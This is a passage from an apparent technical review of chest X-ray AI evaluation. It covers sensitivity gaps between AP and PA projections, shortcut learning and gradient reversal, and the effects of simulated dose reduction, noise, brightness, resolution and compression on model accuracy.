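difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images with the finding. Vendor B's sensitivity for effusion was 27.5 points lower on AP images, and the interval runs from about 19 to 36 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop. Vendor A's drop was 3 points, with an interval from about −4 to 10, so it may have lost no sensitivity or a moderate amount.

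This formula assumes that every image is independent, which is wrong when patients have several images. A better method is to draw patients at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original test. Each time a patient is drawn, all their AP and PA images go into the sample. The evaluator calculates the difference between projections in this sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

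*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of counting images from the same patient as independent when comparing groups of patients on chest X-rays. Chance differences in the false alarm rate were typically 2.1 times as large when patients were resampled instead. The ratio was 1.4 for sensitivity and 1.15 for AUC. The ratios could differ for AP and PA images, but the problem is likely to be at least as serious because patients in intensive care often have many images.

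Manufacturers don't always provide the scores needed for an AUC. Basar and colleagues, for example, had only yes-or-no answers. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues couldn't adjust the thresholds because scores and adjustable settings were not available for both tools. A hospital considering buying a tool should ask for the scores before the trial starts.

### Pneumothorax on supine images

In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested CXR-AID, a commercial tool from Fujifilm, on the hardest AP images, those of supine patients. The images came from emergency and intensive care patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, all of whom had a CT scan within six hours of the X-ray. The researchers counted each side of the chest separately, which gave 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

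Sensitivity was 61.0% (95% interval 50.6–70.4%) and specificity was 94.3% (90.8–96.5%), after adjusting for patients who contributed several cases. The tool found 97.4% of the pneumothoraces larger than 35 mm on CT, but only 44.9% of the smaller ones. Doctors can often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a chest tube, so the misses are less dangerous than you might expect from the overall sensitivity.

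Sensitivity also varied with the location of the pneumothorax and the patient's positioning. It was 69.5% in the upper part of the lung and 37.5% in the lower part, where air often collects when a patient lies flat. The tool found 7 of the 15 pneumothoraces on images of rotated patients and 69 of the other 99. After adjustment for size and other factors, the odds of detection were about one-sixth as high when the patient was rotated, although the interval is wide (0.04 to 0.68 times).

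Skin folds caused 10 of the 19 false alarms. A fold of skin pressed against the detector can leave a line that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung. RSNA's press release shows an AP image from the Danish study, and all four tools mistook the skin fold in that image for a collapsed lung.

Chest tubes are a possible shortcut for the tool, since doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax. In Tokyo, 45% of the pneumothoraces that the tool found and 42% of those it missed had a chest tube on the same side. These similar rates give no sign that the tool relied on tubes.

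Nakamura and colleagues had no upright images for comparison, so their study can't show how much the supine position reduced accuracy. The tool's heatmap also highlights areas without labelling the abnormality, so specialists had to decide whether a highlighted area counted as a pneumothorax. Both sensitivity and specificity therefore depend partly on their judgement.

### Sensitivity by projection in ChestX-ray14

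The Ankara study tested finished products whose training data outsiders can't examine. Pereira and colleagues could compare a network's errors with its training data because they trained it themselves. They used DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer image network, and all of ChestX-ray14. They divided the patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group.

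The network's feature extractor turned each image into a list of numbers, and its disease classifier used those numbers to score the 14 labels. The researchers added a projection classifier that used the same numbers to predict whether the image was AP or PA. They kept its errors from changing the feature extractor, so the extractor learned only from the disease labels. The projection classifier still reached an AUC of 0.993, higher than the network's AUC for any of the 14 labels.

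They then chose one threshold per label and calculated sensitivity separately for AP and PA images. For infiltration, sensitivity was 82% on AP images and 43% on PA images. The table includes the largest gaps and, for comparison, effusion. Its last two columns show the gaps before and after the researchers changed the training to discourage the model from using projection.

| Finding | Sensitivity on AP | Sensitivity on PA | Gap before, points | Gap after, points |
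|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 81.9% | 42.7% | 39.2 | 31.3 |
| Edema | 89.8% | 52.2% | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Consolidation | 87.7% | 53.3% | 34.4 | 17.5 |
| Fibrosis | 45.2% | 77.2% | 32.0 | 6.3 |
| Hernia | 55.0% | 81.9% | 27.6 | 3.2 |
| Pneumonia | 78.8% | 54.5% | 24.3 | 24.2 |
| Effusion | 84.2% | 82.7% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Mean of all 14 | 74.8% | 71.7% | 18.2 | 9.7 |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that sensitivity was higher on whichever projection supplied more of the images with a given finding. This holds for 13 of the 14 labels, all except emphysema, where the difference was small. But the size of the sensitivity gap doesn't closely follow the imbalance between AP and PA images. The gap was 39 points for infiltration and 2 points for effusion, although the two have similar shares of AP images.

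In the last row, average sensitivity differs by only 3 points between projections because the network did better on AP images for some findings and on PA images for others, and these differences largely cancel out. The average gap, which ignores the direction of each difference, is 18.2 points. An evaluator should therefore look at each finding separately.

Ignoring the direction of the gap also has a drawback, since random variation then always produces a gap above zero. This matters most for hernia, because each test group had about 45 images with a hernia, only about seven of them AP. The large gap for hernia and its large improvement after the change in training both depend on very few images.

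### Training the network to ignore projection

To reduce the gaps, Pereira and colleagues used gradient reversal, a method that trains the feature extractor to make the projection classifier fail. The full penalty is

L = L_d(θ_fe, θ_d) + L_p(θ_p) − L_p(θ_fe).

Here θ_fe, θ_d and θ_p are the adjustable weights of the feature extractor, the disease classifier and the projection classifier. The brackets after each penalty list the weights it changes.

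- L_d(θ_fe, θ_d) is the penalty for wrong disease predictions. Reducing it makes both the features and the disease classifier better at detecting disease.
- L_p(θ_p) is the penalty for wrong projection predictions. Reducing it makes the projection classifier better at telling AP from PA using the current features.
- −L_p(θ_fe) is the same projection penalty with its sign reversed. Reducing this term means increasing the projection classifier's errors, so the feature extractor learns to remove the information that the classifier was using.

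The last two terms work against each other. As the projection classifier learns new clues, the feature extractor is trained to remove them. The researchers made the reversed term's training steps a tenth as large as the others, which limits how much the features change to hide projection.

Removing everything that predicts projection would also remove signs of disease, because patients with edema are more likely to have AP images. The researchers gave the projection classifier the correct disease labels during training so that it could account for this link. This reduced the training pressure on the feature extractor to remove signs of edema.

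The average sensitivity gap fell from 18.2 to 9.7 points, while the average AUC fell only from 0.846 to 0.837. The projection classifier's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.612. Some findings had larger drops in AUC than the average, such as edema, which fell from 0.905 to 0.876. The model may have become worse at detecting edema, or it may have relied less on projection, since ranking AP images above PA images raises the overall AUC for edema.

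The reduction in the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers saved many versions of each network during training. For the original network, they chose the version with the lowest disease penalty, but for the new one, they chose the version with the best combination of high AUC and small gap. They made these choices using the same images on which they reported results. A fairer comparison would have used the same rule for both networks and a separate set of test images.

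The network may also have removed less information about the projection than the low projection AUC suggests. The projection classifier had the disease labels during training but not during testing, which could have made it less accurate. Training a new classifier on the finished features would show how much of that information was left.

### What a gap between projections can prove

Pereira and colleagues take the sensitivity gaps as evidence that the network uses projection. That is plausible for edema and infiltration, but a model that ignores projection can also have large gaps.

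One reason sensitivity may differ between AP and PA images is that disease may be more severe in one group. Suppose a tool finds 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones on both AP and PA images, as CXR-AID did on supine images. If 60% of the pneumothoraces on PA images are large but only 20% of those on AP images are, its sensitivity will be 76% on PA images and 55% on AP images. Comparing pneumothoraces of similar size would remove this gap.

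Other findings can also lower specificity. Plesner and colleagues found that specificity for airspace disease was 85–96% on images with at most one finding but 27–69% on images with four or more. Patients who can't stand are likely to have more findings, which could explain much of the lower specificity on AP images. An evaluator can check this by comparing AP and PA images with the same number of findings.

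A difference in how common a finding is on AP and PA images doesn't by itself change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from images with the finding and specificity only from images without it. The difference can still affect both measures through training, because a model that has learned that consolidation is more common on AP images may give every AP image a higher score.

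For example, suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and a score above 1 counts as positive for the finding.

| | PA images | AP images |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the finding | 0 | 1 |
| Average score with the finding | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 84% |
| Specificity | 84% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The model ranks images equally well within each projection, but all its AP scores are one point higher, which produces a sensitivity gap of 34 percentage points. If the average scores with and without the finding were three points apart instead of one, the same shift would cause a gap of only 14 percentage points at a threshold of 2. This may be why Pereira and colleagues found such different gaps for infiltration and effusion. Their network was much worse at detecting infiltration (AUC 0.72) than effusion (0.89), so a similar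 shift in scores would change more of its infiltration classifications.

Calculating AUC separately for AP and PA images helps distinguish whether the model's scores are shifted on one projection or it ranks those images less accurately. If the AUCs are similar but sensitivity is higher and specificity lower on one projection, a separate threshold for each projection could reduce the gap. *CARE-X* (2026) uses such thresholds for heart size. If the AUC is much lower on one projection, no threshold will make the model equally accurate on both. Pereira and colleagues report neither AUC nor specificity by projection, so their results can't show which problem their network had.

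Researchers studying fairness between patient groups make the same distinction. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) uses AUC to compare how well a model ranks images, and error rates at one fixed threshold to detect shifts between groups. Lotfinia and colleagues applied this approach to 117 chest X-ray models. On MIMIC-CXR, none had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups, although the test would usually have missed differences below about 0.08. The false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models. The typical difference was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. The rate still differed significantly in 102 models when the researchers compared images from the same hospital and projection. These comparisons were between racial groups, but different projections can produce the same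 pattern.

An overall AUC well above the AUC within each projection is another clue, as it was with pooled hospitals. On the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 images, where pneumonia is five times as common on AP images as on PA images, the model in the table would have an AUC of 0.83 overall but 0.76 within each projection. The model could gain the extra 0.07 by using projection or by recognising that the AP patients are more ill.

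A model can have similar AUCs on AP and PA images and still rely on projection. Xing, Rasal and colleagues showed this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026). They trained effusion classifiers on ChestX-ray14 images selected to make effusion increasingly common on PA images and rare on AP images, the reverse of the usual pattern. They then used an image generator to redraw each test image in the other projection and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed.

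| Effusion rate in training, PA and AP | Difference in AUC between AP and PA | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 17.9% and 9.9% | 0.081 | 7% |
| 39.7% and 3.8% | 0.062 | 25% |
| 81.0% and 0.6% | 0.084 | 59% |

The classifiers became far more dependent on projection, but the difference in AUC between AP and PA images hardly changed. The overall AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.70, but an evaluator with only one finished model would have no other score to compare with 0.70.

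Redrawing an image changes the projection for the same patient, so it tests for a shortcut much more directly than comparing different patients. But the generator may also add, remove or hide an effusion, a problem that real paired images would avoid. When Xing and colleagues tested their method, separate classifiers found the original effusion status in only about 73% of the redrawn images, so some changed answers are reasonable. The increase from 7% to 59% is still convincing, because the researchers used the same generator to test all the classifiers.

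### Testing on PA images only

Some researchers avoid the issue by using only PA images, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does when comparing models across four public datasets. The choice makes sense there, since a model might otherwise seem to do worse on one dataset just because it has more AP images. PA images are also usually sharper, and the heart's apparent size varies less between them. A model trained and tested only on PA images can't use projection as a shortcut, although it could still use differences between hospitals or machines.

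The main objection to PA-only tests is that they leave out patients who can't stand, who have a large share of the disease. AP images made up 19% of the images in Ankara but showed 39% of the visible effusions. In Denmark, they made up 23% but showed 40% of the airspace disease. A PA-only test of vendor B would have given a sensitivity of 72% for effusion and missed its failure on AP images.

An evaluator also cannot estimate performance on AP images by subtracting a standard amount from the PA result, because the gap varies between datasets. Xing and colleagues trained separate effusion classifiers for each projection, so none of them could benefit from telling AP from PA. On ChestX-ray14, the AUC was 0.86 for PA images and 0.81 for AP images. The gap was larger on BRAX, a Brazilian dataset, with 0.85 for PA and 0.66 for AP. On CheXpert, the AUC was slightly higher for AP images, at 0.93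 compared with 0.91 for PA.

A PA-only test is enough for a tool that will read only PA images, such as one used in an outpatient clinic. A hospital that also plans to use the tool at the bedside should test it on its own portable images first.

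## Measuring the effect of noise, exposure and resolution

Comparing AP with PA images, or one hospital with another, means comparing different patients. An evaluator can avoid this by degrading copies of a set of images by a known amount and running the same system on both versions. The patient, the disease and the label stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the degradation.

Testing a trained model in this way shows whether it would fail if a hospital's images got worse. Developers can also retrain a model on the degraded images to see whether they still contain enough information for the task. A model may fail on degraded images that it could read well after retraining. The noise and photograph studies below tested models that were already trained, while the resolution and compression studies trained new ones.

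### Simulating a lower dose

A detector pixel that receives N X-ray photons on average will receive slightly more or fewer each time. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so the typical variation is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

N / √N = √N.

Noise makes the signal vary from pixel to pixel by about 3% in a patch of lung that gets 1,000 photons per pixel, and by 10% in a patch behind the heart that gets 100. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles both figures.

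An evaluator could simulate a fraction f of the original dose by multiplying each raw detector value by f and then adding noise. If a pixel records N photons on average at the original dose, scaling leaves a variance of f²N, whereas a real image at the lower dose would have a variance of fN, so the added noise needs a variance of f(1 − f)N. For a pixel with 1,000 photons and a quarter of the dose, the scaled value has an average of 250 and a variance of 62.5, so the added noise needs a variance of 187.5.

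Many researchers add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel, but the strength of real photon noise varies across the image, even though large photon counts nearly follow a Gaussian distribution. After the machine's software takes the logarithm of the signal, photon noise has a size of about 1/√N, where N is the photon count, so it is strongest behind the heart and below the diaphragm. Gaussian noise that is right for the lungs is too weak there. The detector and processing software can also make real noise in neighbouring pixels vary together, while simple added noise is independent in each pixel.

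Gaussian noise is a better model of electronic noise, which comes from the detector's circuits and doesn't depend on the number of photons. Electronic noise matters most where the signal is weakest.

### Simulating other defects

| Defect | Usual simulation |
|---|---|
| Blur | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours |
| Brightness shift | Multiply every pixel by the same factor |
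| Contrast shift | Stretch or shrink each pixel's distance from the image's average |
| Lower resolution | Shrink the image, then enlarge it again if the model needs the original size |
| Compression | Save the image at a higher compression ratio and reopen it |

Underexposure on a digital machine shows up mainly as noise, so a brightness shift imitates it poorly. Brightness and contrast shifts better imitate a processing error or a change of scanner. Their effect depends on how the system preprocesses images. If it equalises every image, a uniform brightness change disappears, except where pixels have already reached pure black or white.

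The evaluator can estimate a realistic strength for movement blur from the exposure time. An edge moving at 20 mm per second smears over 0.8 mm in a 40-millisecond exposure and over 2 mm in a 100-millisecond one. A 2 mm smear is about one pixel wide in a 224-pixel image, so shrinking an image to that size already removes most of the detail that the blur would.

### Half and quarter dose

Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*, trained networks on MIMIC-CXR images and tested them on new images at the original dose and at simulated half and quarter doses. To calibrate the simulation, they X-rayed a phantom, a dummy chest made of tissue-like materials, at 15 combinations of voltage and exposure, and measured how much the grey levels varied within small squares of each image. They then added noise to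 the MIMIC-CXR images in 20 bands of brightness, softened the noise slightly and restored the original range of grey levels. A radiographer and a radiologist judged the results realistic.

The table gives the AUCs for images of 254 × 305 pixels.

| Finding | Original dose | Half dose | Quarter dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
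| Edema | 0.939 | 0.938 | 0.932 |
| Enlarged centre of the chest | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Fracture | 0.733 | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| Lung lesion | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.748 |
| Pneumonia | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.760 |

The largest fall in AUC was 0.017, for pneumonia at a quarter of the dose. The largest change given in the abstract is 0.014, which is the fall between half and quarter dose. The AUC for lung lesions rose by 0.014. At half the original width and height, no AUC changed by more than 0.005.

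These changes were probably small in large part because the images were small. Erenstein and colleagues added the noise at full resolution and then shrank the images, so each new pixel averaged about a hundred original ones. They measured the noise at quarter dose as about seven times weaker after shrinking. Images read at 1,024 pixels would keep more of it. Noise could easily hide the thin line of a pneumothorax, but they left that condition out because 30 of 100 random images with that label showed a drain.

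At quarter dose, the AUC for an enlarged centre of the chest fell from 0.779 to 0.717 on PA images alone, but by only 0.012 across both projections. The combined drop may be smaller because the overall AUC includes many pairs of one AP and one PA image, and noise does little to stop a model from telling the two projections apart.

Erenstein and colleagues found that AUCs on AP and PA images differed by 0.087 on average, and they conclude that positioning matters more than dose. However, positioning may not be the cause of the difference, because AP and PA images show different patients.

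### Noise strong enough to break a model

Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger noise in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*. They used clean images to train segmentation networks, which outlined the lungs or heart pixel by pixel, and classifiers, which decided which of two diseases an image showed. They then added noise to the test images.

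For photon noise, they drew a random count for each pixel from a Poisson distribution with a mean of I × 1,000/s², where I is the pixel's brightness from 0 to 1 and s is the severity. They then divided the count by 1,000/s² to turn it back into a brightness, which has a mean of I and a standard deviation of s√(I/1,000). For electronic noise, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × s. The last two columns below compare the two kinds of noise on a mid-grey pixel.

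| Severity | Photons per fully bright pixel | Photon noise | Electronic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 27.8 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 15.6 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

At the same severity number, electronic noise is about 4.5 times as strong as photon noise on a mid-grey pixel. At severity 10, electronic noise would turn about 60% of mid-grey pixels pure black or pure white.

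Jiu and colleagues report that lung segmentation deteriorated sharply at this level. They measured it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The score fell by 0.843 under the strongest electronic noise and by 0.387 under the strongest photon noise. Heart segmentation was less affected, with a drop of 0.27 under electronic noise and none under photon noise.

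The lung score clearly collapses under noise, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The results list a score of 0.86 on clean images and 0.13 on noisy ones, a fall of 0.73. A fall of 0.843 would need a clean score of about 0.97. The scores also appear to recover at severity 8 before collapsing at 10. Jiu and colleagues suggest that moderate noise may help the networks generalise, but a mistake in the table is at least as likely. At severity 8, the table pairs a Dice score of 0.78 with an overlap score (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.91, although the overlap score can never be higher than the Dice score.

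Electronic noise wasn't necessarily more damaging than photon noise. The lung score was 0.82 under electronic noise at severity 2, which is about as strong as photon noise at severity 9. Under photon noise at severities 8 and 10, the score was only about 0.5.

Classification mostly degraded more gradually, with two exceptions. The AUC for telling pneumothorax from atelectasis fell from 0.737 to 0.382 under the strongest photon noise. The AUC for telling effusion from edema fell from 0.740 to 0.278 under the strongest electronic noise.

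An AUC of 0.278 means that the network ranked most pairs the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would give 0.722. If the noise had erased all the information, the AUC would be about 0.5, so something in the noisy images still separated the two groups. Projection is a possible cause. In ChestX-ray14, which supplied these images, 88% of images with edema are AP, compared with 51% of those with effusion, so classifying by projection alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.69 on this task. For edema against pleural thickening, one of the tasks that held up better, it would give about 0.80, compared with the networks' 0.881 on clean images. Some of the apparent robustness to noise may therefore come from networks still recognising AP images through the noise.

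The contrast between fragile segmentation and robust classification is also weaker than it looks, because a Dice score can fall to 0 while a classifier with no skill still has an AUC of 0.5. Jiu and colleagues say that the average AUC for the three pairs of diseases that look quite different stayed well above chance at the strongest noise. But subtracting their average falls of 0.212 and 0.230 from their clean results leaves chance-level AUCs of about 0.52 and 0.50.

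Jiu and colleagues describe severity 10 as a stress test and severity 1 as a realistic low dose, but even severity 1 may be harsher than that because they seem to have added the noise after shrinking the segmentation images to 512 pixels. Each resized pixel covers about 28 original pixels at PadChest's average spacing, so 1,000 photons per resized pixel would be only about 36 per original pixel, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 per pixel they cite as normal for conventional machines.

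The formula also treats brighter areas as having received more X-rays, whereas the white areas of a normal chest X-ray received the fewest. The simulation still adds more noise to the white areas, as a real low dose does, but the amounts are unlikely to be right.

### Brightness and contrast shifts

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four models based on JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA model learns from unlabelled images by predicting a representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. They left the models unchanged, trained small classifiers on the models' outputs for 78,468 ChestX-ray14 images, and tested the classifiers on 1,000 others. They applied noise, brightness shifts and contrast shifts at four levels each. The table gives the average AUC over 14 labels at the last level.

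| Model | Clean | Noise, standard deviation 0.5 | Brightness × 2.2 | Contrast × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The first three models, which were trained on medical images, were barely affected by noise but lost accuracy when brightness or contrast changed. I-JEPA, which was trained on ordinary photographs, showed the opposite pattern. A test with only one type of defect would therefore have ranked the models wrongly.

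The clean AUCs are so low that noise could not lower them much. With a different classifier, CheXWorld had a clean AUC of 0.70, which noise reduced to 0.61. The model that had seemed unaffected by noise started at only 0.58. Evaluators should run this kind of test on a system that works well on clean images.

Mansur and colleagues also measured how much each model's internal representation changed, and found that brightness and contrast shifts often did the most damage at the first, supposedly mildest, level. The four brightness factors were 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.2, so the first level removed 70% of the brightness and the two middle levels were milder.

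All of these shifts are large. If the software caps pixel values, multiplying brightness by 2.2 turns every pixel above about 45% of full brightness pure white. Even the weakest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, is more than twice as strong as photon noise at severity 1 on Jiu and colleagues' scale. The results show which defects each model is sensitive to, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scanner would cause problems.

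### Photographs of X-ray films

Some clinics have no digital file to send and may photograph the X-ray film with a phone instead, which can change brightness, contrast, sharpness and compression all at once. In *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, Ridhi, Robert and colleagues (2024) tested qXR, a commercial tool for detecting signs of tuberculosis, on 1,278 digital X-rays from Bihar, India, and on smartphone photographs of the printed films. The research team included staff of Qure.ai, which makes the tool.

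The AUC was 0.9509 on the digital originals and 0.9367 on the photographs, a difference of 0.014 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.025). At the manufacturer's threshold, the tool flagged 92.2% of the digital images that most of the radiologists considered positive, and 90.8% of the matching photographs. It cleared 82.1% of the negative digital images and 79.2% of the matching photographs.

Using the same patients in both groups made these comparisons more precise. The interval for the 1.5-point difference in flagged positives runs from −0.3 to 3.2 points. It would have run from about −1.5 to 4.4 points if the photographs had come from an equally large group of different patients.

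The total number of positive results can stay about the same even when many individual results change. The tool's answer changed between the two formats for 121 of the 1,278 patients (9.5%), from positive to negative in 57 cases and from negative to positive in 64. Ridhi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.58, but their test only measures whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. The result would be similar if half the answers had changed, as long as they were split evenly between the two directions. For comparison, one radiologist changed 7% of their readings between formats and another changed 24%.

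The label could vary too, because it came from radiologists rather than a laboratory test. When Ridhi and colleagues used the radiologists' readings of the photographs as the reference instead, the tool did slightly better on the photographs (0.952 against 0.948). The photographs were also good, because staff put each film on a lightbox in a dark room, turned off the flash and held the phone parallel to the film. The tool could do much worse on a hurried photograph of a film held against a window.

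### Resolution, finding by finding

Developers shrink nearly every image before a model processes it, so lost resolution affects images of healthy and ill patients alike, whatever the quality of the X-ray machine. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* compares models trained at different image sizes on 816,183 images from seven datasets. Its preprint, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), reports the results for each radiographic finding. The table shows the AUC of the best model at each image size, averaged over the datasets that label that finding.

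| Finding | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small focal lesions | 0.786 | 0.821 | 0.035 (0.022 to 0.049) |
| Pneumothorax | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.023 (0.012 to 0.034) |
| Atelectasis | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.016 (0.005 to 0.027) |
| Pneumonia | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.017) |
| Consolidation | 0.828 | 0.837 | 0.009 (0.004 to 0.014) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.004 (0.000 to 0.009) |
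| Cardiomegaly | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.000 (−0.005 to 0.005) |

Low resolution can obscure small findings while leaving large ones visible. A 6 mm nodule is about three pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and seven in a 512-pixel image, while an enlarged heart is obvious in both. An average over all labels would hide this difference, so a developer who reports that 224 pixels is "enough" should say which findings that applies to.

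*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) reproduces an older test of DenseNet-121 in which the AUC for pneumothorax rose with image resolution, from 0.856 at 256 pixels to 0.878 at 512 and 0.887 at 2,048. The AUC for cardiomegaly fell from 0.816 at 256 pixels to 0.799 at 2,048.

A larger image contains everything that a smaller copy does, so a fall in accuracy at higher resolution must come from the training. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer*, only two of 15 comparisons showed a significant gain from 512 to 1,024 pixels, and one model's average AUC on ChestX-ray14 dropped from 0.800 to 0.734. The researchers used the same learning rate at every size and smaller batches at the larger sizes, which may not have suited every model. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes a similar difficulty.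 Training from scratch on high-resolution images produced nothing useful, but starting at 224 pixels and then moving up to 512 gave better results. The lack of a gain at 1,024 pixels is therefore weak evidence that the extra detail is useless.

The effect of resolution is even harder to isolate when the model changes along with the image size. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (Agarwal and Sinha, 2025) reports 2–3% higher accuracy on three findings with low-resolution images than an earlier paper got with high-resolution ones. But it also used different models and treated uncertain labels differently, so the comparison doesn't show that shrinking the images was harmless.

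### Compression and file format

The closest controlled test of compression, *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, used mammograms. Its models were trained and tested on images compressed with JPEG 2000, a newer method than ordinary JPEG. The AUC stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 at ratios up to 5,000 to 1, then fell to 0.81 at 10,000 to 1 and 0.78 at 11,000 to 1. The JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR is only about eight times smaller than the uncompressed DICOM files, so ordinary compression is unlikely to hide much disease from a model trained on similar files, although results could differ somewhat for chest X-rays and ordinary JPEG.

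The choice of file format may matter more. *Deep convolutional network-based chest radiographs screening model for pneumoconiosis* tests a model that screens for a lung disease caused by dust. At 256 pixels, the model's accuracy was 0.87 with JPEG files and 0.90 with DICOM files. At 512 pixels, it was 0.89 and 0.95, respectively. The validation set had 495 patients, so the gap at 256 pixels could easily be due to chance, but the gap at 512 pixels is less likely to be. Converting DICOM to JPEG also changes the grey range and the number of grey levels, so compression may have contributed little to the difference.

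### Choosing realistic strengths

An evaluator can use the deviation indices in a hospital's records to decide how much noise to simulate. If only one image in a hundred has an index below −6, or about a quarter of the intended exposure, then simulating a quarter of the dose is already a severe test for that hospital. Results at ten photons per pixel would not show how well a model works on the hospital's patients.

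Shrinking images to 224 pixels has the best-documented harm at realistic strengths, mainly to the detection of small lesions and pneumothorax. Cutting the dose to a half or a quarter does little harm to the detection of most findings tested when the model reads small images, but this may not hold for a high-resolution model looking for fine lines. Brightness and contrast are worth testing on every new scanner, since some models are sensitive to them and a simple correction may be enough. That test should count how many answers change at the working threshold, because AUC, the only accuracy measure that Erenstein and colleagues and Mansur and colleagues report, does not detect a shift in all scores together.

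Real images can also have several defects at once. A bedside image of a large patient may be noisy, blurred and low in contrast, and together these defects may reduce a model's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. The simplest way to test this is to apply the defects together in the order they would occur, with blur and noise first, then processing, then shrinking and compression.

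Simulation can't easily reproduce the most common problems of bedside images. Erenstein and colleagues found visible quality problems in 52 of 100 random AP images and 15 of 100 random PA images. The worst involved shallow breathing, rotation, cropping and missing anatomy. Software can crop an image, but shallow breathing and rotation change how the anatomy is laid out. Erenstein and colleagues suggest X-raying cadavers repeatedly, which would reproduce changes in dose and rotation but not a natural breath. Repeat examinations are a better source of comparison images. When a radiographer retakes a poor image a few minutes later and the hospital keeps both, the evaluator has a bad and a good image of the same patient with the same disease.

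## Grading image quality and deciding which images to exclude

Researchers who leave poor images out of a test set can raise an AI system's reported accuracy without changing the system. An evaluator therefore needs to know who graded the images, how strictly they graded them, and what happened to the images that failed.

### How many images are poor

Dasegowda and colleagues list the share of chest X-rays that radiographers rejected in eight studies. The rejection rates were 4% and 5% in two US studies, 7% in Australia, 9% in Ethiopia, 10% in Namibia, 11% in Iran, 15% in Pakistan and 37% in Nigeria. These rates are rough, since the review's text instead gives 23% for Pakistan and about 9% for one of the US studies.

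Far more images fail when researchers apply formal criteria. The review cites Tschauner and colleagues, who found that only 4% of children's chest X-rays met every European criterion, and Okeji and colleagues, who passed 17% of 800 images from a Nigerian hospital. The most common fault in the Nigerian images was poor collimation (83%), which usually means the beam covered more of the body than necessary. This gives the patient extra radiation but rarely hides disease. Shoulder blades over the lungs (38%), poor exposure (28%) and rotation (27%) matter more for diagnosis. *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning in chest x-ray* cites a larger study of 64,315 images, most of which failed at least one criterion.

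Dasegowda and colleagues suggest that radiographers keep many images with minor faults, or with faults they cannot fix, such as a shallow breath in a ventilated patient. This could explain why Jones and colleagues found a reject rate of only 3% for portable images in one of the US studies, even though Erenstein and colleagues saw quality problems in about half of the AP images they checked. A low reject rate is therefore poor evidence that a hospital's images are good.

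Hospitals usually don't archive rejected images, so public datasets contain mostly images that a radiographer accepted. An AI tool that runs on the X-ray machine, before the radiographer checks the image, will probably process worse images than those its developers tested it on.

### Human and automatic graders

Radiologists can be lenient too. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, they rated 493 of 499 images good or excellent and none poor, but noted that 36 of the images did not show the whole lung, which would fail the usual coverage rule. Testing the AI system on these images gives little evidence of how it handles poor ones.

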